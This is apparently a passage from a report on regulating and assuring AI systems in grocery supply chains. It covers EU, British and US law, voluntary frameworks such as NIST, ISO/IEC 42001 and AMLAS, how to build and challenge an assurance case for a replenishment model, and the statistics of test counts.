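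| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | NIS2, through national laws |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses in Annex III, including worker management |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties |
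| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk safety components; AI requirements for machinery |

### Britain and the United States

Britain has no general AI statute. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services, but not food, so they placed no duties on M&S or the Co-op as grocers. At the parliamentary hearing on the attacks, M&S's chairman said he had reason to believe two other large British companies had suffered serious attacks that went unreported. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends the regime to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT. It doesn't add food retail, but it could affect a grocer's IT contractor. Existing data protection law applies to systems that rank the workers who pick orders, and workplace safety law applies to robots.

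The United States has no general federal AI law. Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. That duty depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so a food company would need to check the rule's status and scope. Some states also regulate warehouse work. California, for example, requires large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of their quotas, whether a person or an algorithm sets them.

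### Does cybersecurity law reach further than AI law?

AI law seems to apply to few inventory systems. Ordinary forecasting, replenishment, stock allocation and routing are not classed as high-risk, and the duties that remain are light. It is less clear that cybersecurity law applies to most inventory systems.

Whether cybersecurity law covers an ordering system depends on the firm that runs it. The EU's NIS2 directive covers the ordering systems of large EU food manufacturers and wholesalers, but not those of most hauliers or of companies that only run shops. British and American grocers have even fewer duties. Without a count of inventory systems by owner and country, it is a guess to say that the law covers most of them, though this is probably roughly right within the EU.

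Cybersecurity law doesn't cover every failure, even where it applies. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. That includes falsified sales records and a vendor outage, but not a forecast that is too high because a rival store has opened across the road. Neither NIS2 nor the AI Act's high-risk rules would require the retail chain to find that error, so it has to rely on its own tests and contracts.

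### The joint principles for AI in operational technology

CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance for AI connected to physical equipment. Its four principles address operators of critical infrastructure, but a cold store or an automated warehouse has many of the same problems.

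**Understand AI.** The firm should train staff to check an AI system's output against another source, such as a thermometer, and to work without the system when it fails. It should also write down operating procedures and divide responsibilities among itself, the AI vendor, the equipment supplier and any contractor who connects the AI system to the equipment. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

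Before buying an AI system, a firm should write a business case that compares it with established alternatives to judge whether AI suits the task. In the agencies' fictional example, a system has to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. Contracts should require vendors to disclose AI features, explain where the models run, report signs that the AI may give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. In a refrigerated warehouse, temperature readings should be sent out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back to the controllers.

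For governance and assurance, the agencies advise that senior managers should commit to the arrangements and give named people responsibility for data, models and operation. The firm should add AI to its existing security audits and test each system away from live equipment first, then on realistic hardware. It should also set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, so they are harder to apply to machinery.

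The firm should build in oversight and a safe way for its AI systems to fail. It should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and record AI actions under a separate identity from those of people and other machines. It should also define safe operating limits and keep people involved in critical decisions. Its incident plan should cover AI failures, including how to bypass the system.

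The guidance creates no legal obligations. It also gives few numbers outside its fictional example, so the cold store has to choose its own limits.

### What other voluntary documents ask a firm to produce

| Document | What the firm should have afterwards |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards agency NIST | Policies and named owners; a description of each system and whom it affects; test measures and results; a ranked list of risks and responses |
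| NIST's profile on cybersecurity and AI (preliminary draft, December 2025) | Ranked security goals for protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI |
| NIST SP 800-161 | A strategy and policy for supplier cybersecurity, plans for individual systems, and risk assessments of suppliers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An AI policy, risk and impact assessments, a statement of which controls apply and why, internal audits and management reviews |
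| ETSI TS 104 223 (2025), since reissued as European standard EN 304 223 | A threat model, an inventory of models and data, records of where data came from, codes for checking model files, test results and logs |

The grocery chain can use the same records for more than one document. Its map of automated decisions already covers much of the system description NIST calls for and the inventory ETSI calls for, and its vendor checks cover part of SP 800-161. None of the documents sets a minimum forecast accuracy.

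### Why a certified management system doesn't certify a model

Accredited bodies can certify a firm against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor examines how the firm manages AI, including whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems. A certified vendor could still supply a model whose forecasts are 10% too low for 200 of the chain's products. The vendor may have recorded the test and followed its own procedure, but accepted the model based on its average error across all customers.

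Auditors also work from samples. If a vendor runs 60 models and the auditor checks the records of five chosen at random, the chance that they include the model the chain uses is one in 12. The certificate may cover only one office or product line, so the chain should read its scope. It should also ask what problems the vendor's process revealed in this model and what the vendor did about them.

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management in organisations that provide AI. The others were still in development. A certificate is useful evidence that a vendor is likely to handle problems properly, but a buyer also needs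 test results for the model itself before accepting it.

### Three systems compared

| | Stock forecaster | Task allocation by workers' speed | Robot's machine-learning safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Not high-risk; support staff's understanding of AI | High-risk from 2 December 2027, unless already in use and unchanged | High-risk if the robot needs outside assessment; detailed duties come through machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
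| NIS2, if the firm is in scope | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Cyber Resilience Act, for the maker | Covers installed software sold in the EU, seldom hosted or home-built systems | Same as for the forecaster | Covers the robot and its software |
| Machinery Regulation | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | From 20 January 2027, with outside assessment if the model is "self-evolving" |
| Britain | No AI-specific statute | Data protection and employment law | Machinery and workplace safety law |
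| United States | No general federal AI law | Quota laws in some states | Workplace safety law |
| Voluntary document to start with | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001, for its impact assessment | The joint principles |

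## Building and judging the assurance case

The grocery chain has to make its own argument that a particular ordering model is fit for use, because neither EU law nor a certified management system shows that it is. An assurance case sets out that argument and its evidence so that someone else can check them. Writing one takes time that the chain could spend on backups or shelf counts, so the first question is whether AI systems need one.

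### Do AI systems need assurance of their own?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. **They act at scale.** One model sets orders for 20,000 products every evening, so one fault can spoil thousands of orders before anyone reads the first.
2. **They fail without stopping.** A forecast that is 10% too low still arrives on time, and the chain's alarm takes 29 days on average to detect it.
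3. **They change after approval.** Retraining or a vendor's update can replace the model that the firm tested.
4. **They impose losses on firms that didn't choose them.** If a grocer's model orders too much and then stops ordering, the factory is left with the stock.

Ordinary IT controls mostly check that a system is running and that no intruder has broken in. If that is true, a model can pass both checks while losing money for its owner and others. Someone should therefore have to show that its decisions are acceptable.

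A sceptic can answer that public accounts of the attacks on M&S, the Co-op, UNFI, Jaguar Land Rover and Europe's supermarket refrigerators describe intrusions and outages, and that none attributes the losses to a faulty or manipulated AI model. On this view, a firm with a limited budget should spend it on continuity planning and normal security, and treat the model like any other software.

That record is biased toward outages, because an outage empties shelves and forces a company to explain itself, while the losses from a bad forecast are mixed into the figures for waste and missed sales. Errors that cause no outage can still be expensive. The retailers that worked with the researchers Rekik and Syntetos raised their sales by 4% to 8% by correcting stock records, and Nike blamed about $100 million of lost sales on planning software that was running throughout. Continuity plans would not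 have helped in either case, because they take effect only when someone declares an incident.

But neither case involved machine learning, which also weakens the argument for treating AI separately. The four premises support assurance for any automated ordering system. A conventional order formula can also set 20,000 orders an evening. A wrong delivery time in its settings causes shortages without an error message, its vendor can update it, and its mistakes can leave a factory with unwanted stock.

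Machine learning models differ from written rules mainly in being harder to inspect. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of these models replace a detailed specification with training data. A reviewer can work out what the rule "five days' demand plus 74 units" will do in a heatwave, but nobody can predict a forecasting model's behaviour by reading its weights. The evidence for a model therefore has to come from data, tests and monitoring, and retraining can make that evidence out of date even if the code stays the same.

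The sceptic is probably right about what to pay for first. In an earlier example, unnoticed forecast errors cost the chain £290,000 a year. A £5.8 million outage once every 20 years would cost the same on average, and the 2025 attacks on retailers cost far more than that. The chain should have working backups and a rehearsed fallback before it writes a long assurance case for its forecaster. It still needs a short case, which should cover outages and intrusions as well as forecast errors, because the same limits and fallback protect against all three.

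### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, which make the same kind of argument about physical danger. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces those to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Most use a model of reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. Applied to the store's forecaster, it looks like this:

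- **Claim:** next year's forecasts will be no more than 5% too low on average.
- **Evidence:** in a year-long backtest, the average shortfall was 2%.
- **Argument linking the two:** next year's demand will resemble last year's.
- **Exception:** a competitor may open nearby.

The evidence makes the claim more likely but doesn't prove it, so a reader needs to see the test result, the reasoning that connects it to the claim, and the conditions under which the claim might not hold.

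Hawkins advises separating three kinds of argument. A risk argument covers how the firm controls each danger, for example by capping orders. A confidence argument covers why readers should trust the evidence, for example because the testers kept later sales out of the backtest. An operational argument covers what staff must keep doing, such as counting the stock on shelves every month. When authors mix the three, the case rambles and readers lose sight of how the firm controls the main risks.

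### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York. It sets out what evidence a team should collect while building a model and provides template arguments in which to use that evidence.

| Stage | What the team does | For the store's forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the component, its surroundings and what the wider system needs from it | Each product's service level must stay at 85% or above with four-day deliveries |
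| 2. Requirements | Turns those needs into measures of performance and robustness | Forecasts average no more than 5% too low, including in promotions and heatwaves |
| 3. Data | Checks that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Recent sales from similar stores, sold-out days marked, enough promotions in every season |
| 4. Learning | Records design choices and tests candidate models | A log of settings and of the models the team rejected |
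| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen model on data its developers have not used | Another team runs a backtest on withheld weeks, with extra difficult ones |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in the real system and monitors the assumptions | A parallel run, then alarms on forecast errors and delivery times |

When a stage gives a poor result, the team returns to an earlier one. For example, if the forecaster fails on wet bank holidays, the team may need more data from such days.

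Many mistakes can enter at the second stage. In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues require a car to detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, and to report a sign that isn't there in under 1% of frames. They combine these requirements and a limit on position errors into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection, which the model must also reach in rain, fog and glare. For the store, a forecast that is 5% too low gives a service level of 86%, so the 5% limit just satisfies the 85% requirement.

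Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold is rarely enough. The 5% limit applies to each product separately, but the chain's losses also depend on how many products go wrong together. Suppose a forecast that is 10% too low costs the chain £50 a day per product. If 35 products have that error for the same reason, the chain loses £50,750 in the 29 days before the alarm goes off, which exceeds its limit of £50,000 per event. The team therefore needs a second requirement on how quickly it detects shared errors.

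AMLAS was designed for claims about physical safety, as distinct from reliability or performance, so a grocer who applies it to financial loss is adapting it. It suits models that learn from examples with known answers, such as demand forecasters, but was not designed for language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error. An ordering agent would also need tests with repeated runs.

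Teams have used AMLAS on systems for sepsis treatment, emergency braking and wildfire alerts. These projects suggest that the method is workable, but not that the resulting systems fail less often. Paterson and colleagues were still evaluating how well AMLAS produces a clear assurance case.

### A case for the replenishment model

The chain's top claim could be:

*Over the next 12 months, the chance that any single event involving the replenishment model costs the chain more than £50,000 is below 10%.*

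An event here means all the effects of one cause until staff correct it, and its cost is whatever comes on top of the model's normal errors. The claim holds only under these conditions:

- The chain uses the tested version of the model with the tested settings.
- Deliveries take four days at every stage.
- Each product has at least a year of sales history.
- Total demand stays between half and double last year's level.
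- Someone with authority to switch the model off is on duty every evening.

Five subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** a feed fault affects at most 5,000 products for at most two days | Faults inserted into a copy of each feed; random shelf counts | Over a bank holiday weekend, nobody may look for three days |
| **Model:** forecasts average no more than 5% too low for any product | Backtest on sales from after training; parallel run | Next year's customers may behave differently |
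| **Security:** nobody can change the forecasts of 200 products for five days unnoticed | Gradual and sudden tampering tests; nightly check with saved histories | Testers tried only the attacks they had thought of |
| **Guardrails:** a separate program holds orders above the cap or spending limit | Test orders just above and below each limit; false orders in the buyer's queue | A 10% bias passes every limit |
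| **Fallback:** staff can replace the model's orders within one day | Timed drills, including one at night | The fallback may use the same wrong stock record |

Some doubts should lead to changes in the system. A feed fault that costs £5 a day for each of 5,000 products reaches the claimed limit of £50,000 in two days. If staff take three days to notice, the fault costs £75,000 and the claim is false. The chain could pay for weekend cover, or divide the feed again so that a fault affects at most 3,000 products and costs £45,000 over three days.

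Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of a feed fault that lasted a week. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the backtest used stock records that staff corrected later, its good result is weaker evidence that the forecasts are good, though this flaw doesn't show that they are bad.

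Researchers call recorded doubts defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends writing down why each doubt matters, how severe and likely it is, and what assumptions lie behind the team's answer. This record is most useful when the team dismisses a doubt. Suppose the team decides that an unforeseen attack on sales records wouldn't last, because monthly shelf counts would expose it. If the chain later cuts the counts to one a year, the team can see from the card that the doubt is open again.

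*Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further and proposes a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. Someone outside the chain's forecasting team could write two pages arguing how the model will lose more than £50,000 this year. If the team can't rebut this argument, the chain shouldn't approve the model for all 20,000 products.

### What test counts prove

A clean set of tests still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a system fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

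upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 30 clean runs, the true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be 5%, since a system with that rate would still pass all 30 about 21% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

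One failure in 30 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15%. The chain would need about 4,700 runs with only one failure to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the team fixes the fault, the count restarts, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

Thirty clean runs would be just enough to support the chain's top claim of less than 10% a year if each run simulated a year of ordering and the runs were independent. Simulated runs often aren't independent. A conventional forecaster that replays last year 30 times places the same orders every time, so the chain has only one distinct result. An ordering agent may act differently in each run, as agents did in the 30-run Beer Game study. But those runs all used the same demand, so the number of runs doesn't show how the agents would handle a different demand pattern.

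Varying the demand helps, but every run still relies on the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator always delivers goods in four days, even 3,000 runs can't test a six-day delay. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the model fail, only evidence from outside the simulator can reduce that chance, no matter how many runs are added.

Products that share a data feed cause a similar problem. If the results for any two of *n* products have a correlation ρ, a rough estimate of how many independent results they are worth is:

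effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With 3,000 products and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 10. Even a million products would not raise it above 10 at that correlation. Ten clean results leave an upper bound of about 26%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent results would give. The formula for effective sample size strictly applies to averages, so it is only a guide here.

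When testing for faults in the feed itself, each evening counts as one test, however many products the feed covers. After a year without a fault, the upper bound on the chance of a fault is still about 0.8% a night, or about three faults a year. To show by observation alone that the feed fails less than once every five years, the chain would have to watch it for 15 years without a fault. The chain can show much sooner that a fault would do little harm, so the data subclaim limits the number of products and days affected instead of the number of faults.

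The 10% in the top claim is therefore partly a judgement. Some researchers calculate overall confidence from the confidence in each subclaim, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that such methods give trustworthy results. For example, if confidence in each of the five subclaims is 95%, multiplying gives 77%. Multiplying is correct only if the subclaims fail independently, but a wrong stock record could make both the guardrails and the fallback fail.

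### Questions for an independent assessor

The assessor shouldn't report to the team that built the model or depend on its approval for future work. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that auditors had followed paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground, according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. An assessor should therefore rerun at least one test from the original data and watch at least one drill. Useful questions include:

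- Who set the pass mark, and did they set it before seeing the results?
- Does the version in use tonight match the version in the test report?
- What happened in the worst week and to the 10 worst products?
- How many of the test runs were independent, and what did they share?
- Which doubts did the team dismiss, on what assumptions, and who agreed?
- Which known problems remain open, and what could each one cost?
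- What do the buyers and store staff think is wrong with the system?
- If the duty manager switched the model off now, who would place tonight's orders?

Haddon-Cave also cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a researcher at York, that teams often have the skills to build a case but not to challenge one. The chain may need two assessors, one who understands machine learning and one who has run a depot. They could also approve the model with limits. For example, if only the data subclaim is weak, they could approve it for 3,000 products until the team has divided the feed.

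### When to reopen the case

A case applies to one system in one setting, so it needs a list of events that reopen it:

| Event | What the team checks again |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Data, backtest, forecast changes for each product and the alarm thresholds |
| Vendor update | Nightly check with saved histories, then the full acceptance test; vendor access |
| New supplier | Delivery times, order caps and, if an agent reads the supplier's messages, the injection tests |
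| Incident or near miss | The subclaim that failed, and every other subclaim based on the same assumption |
| Broken condition | Whether the top claim still holds; the model goes to fallback for the affected products until then |

A new supplier can invalidate the assurance case even if the model doesn't change. If the supplier takes six days to deliver to the national centre instead of four, the centre's order-up-to level is too low.

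A team that retrains its model every night can't repeat the whole assessment each time. Instead, it can ask the assessor to approve a retraining procedure with fixed limits. For example, a new model could take over automatically if it passes the backtest and no product's forecast differs from the previous model's by more than 5%. Small changes can add up over many nights, so the team should also compare each new model with the last one that an assessor examined.

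Some events reveal hazards that nobody listed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that reached clinical trials with an AMLAS case. Clinicians using it found that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, so the team had to return to the first stage.

Dividing an assurance case into modules can limit the work of updating it. A new supplier, for example, would mean reviewing the data module again but not the fallback module. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe this approach in *Safety Cases* but call its wider adoption an open question.

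### Sharing evidence without exposing trade secrets

The evidence is often split among several firms. The vendor knows how it trained the forecasting model, the retail chain knows its stock errors, and the factory knows how much orders vary. The vendor can offer a conditional guarantee, for example that forecasts will average no more than 5% too low if the retailer supplies complete sales data every evening. The retailer can then use the guarantee in its own assurance case and show that it has met the conditions. An assessor could also check the vendor's evidence in confidence and give every customer the same summary of the version tested, the results and the unresolved doubts.

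The factory needs less detail. The chain could tell it the largest order the guardrails allow, how long the fallback would take to start and when the case was last reopened. None of this reveals the forecasting method, though the largest order may be commercially sensitive.

Retailers could also pool their failure counts, even if none wants to publish its own. Suppose three of them want only the total. The first adds a secret random number, say 847, to its count of 2 and passes on 849. The second adds its count of 0, the third adds its count of 3, and the first gets back 852. It subtracts 847 and announces a total of five failures. No firm sees another's count, although the first and third could work out the second's by sharing their numbers, and any of them could lie.

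Pooling the firms' records adds less evidence than it seems to if they share a vendor. Ten retailers with 300 clean evenings each have 3,000 in total, but a fault at the vendor would hit all ten on the same evening. For such faults they have only 300 independent tests, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

### Do assurance cases encourage wishful thinking?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression system. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the danger. The aircraft's manufacturers took four years to write the case, and most of the engineers and crew at the Nimrod's base didn't know it existed. About 40% of the risks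 remained open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one.

The review, extracted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, put the cost at over £400,000 and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People could make the same assumption about a forecaster that has run for three years without an obvious failure.

Nancy Leveson, who created STPA, examined the wider problem in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her objections in *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list. She argued that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers share this confirmation bias. Reviewers also can't be experts in every kind of argument, and much of the design they need to see is proprietary. Leveson prefers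 detailed rules based on past accidents, like those in civil aviation.

Supporters reply that a good case records doubts and goes to an independent reviewer who tries to find flaws in it. Peter Wilkinson argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators emphasise rigorous challenge so strongly. He had helped set up the Australian regulator, so he was defending a system he knew well and had a stake in. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended making them shorter and writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", according to MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

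The evidence for the reply is thin. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for the British safety regulator, which found good support for the idea that safety cases improve hazard identification, but mixed views on whether they improve safety culture. The review covered perceived benefits, not accident rates. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at York and include two of the creators of AMLAS, concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, but add that the same is true of most safety activities because their effects are very hard to measure.

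Recording doubts doesn't fully prevent confirmation bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that the search for doubts can also be biased without a systematic process. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias. Outside reviewers help, but *Assurance 2.0* observes that they usually arrive late, when changing the system is expensive.

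In the mailing-list discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae suggested experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss, and whether telling them that a system is probably safe makes them miss more. The chain could run such an experiment cheaply by planting 10 known flaws in a copy of its assurance case and telling only half its reviewers that the model has a good record.

Comparing the doubts that two reviewers find separately can also help estimate how many neither has found. Suppose one finds 12 doubts, the other finds 10, and six are the same. If they search independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. If both reviewers trust the model for the same reasons, they will tend to overlook the same problems, and the true number will be higher than the estimate.
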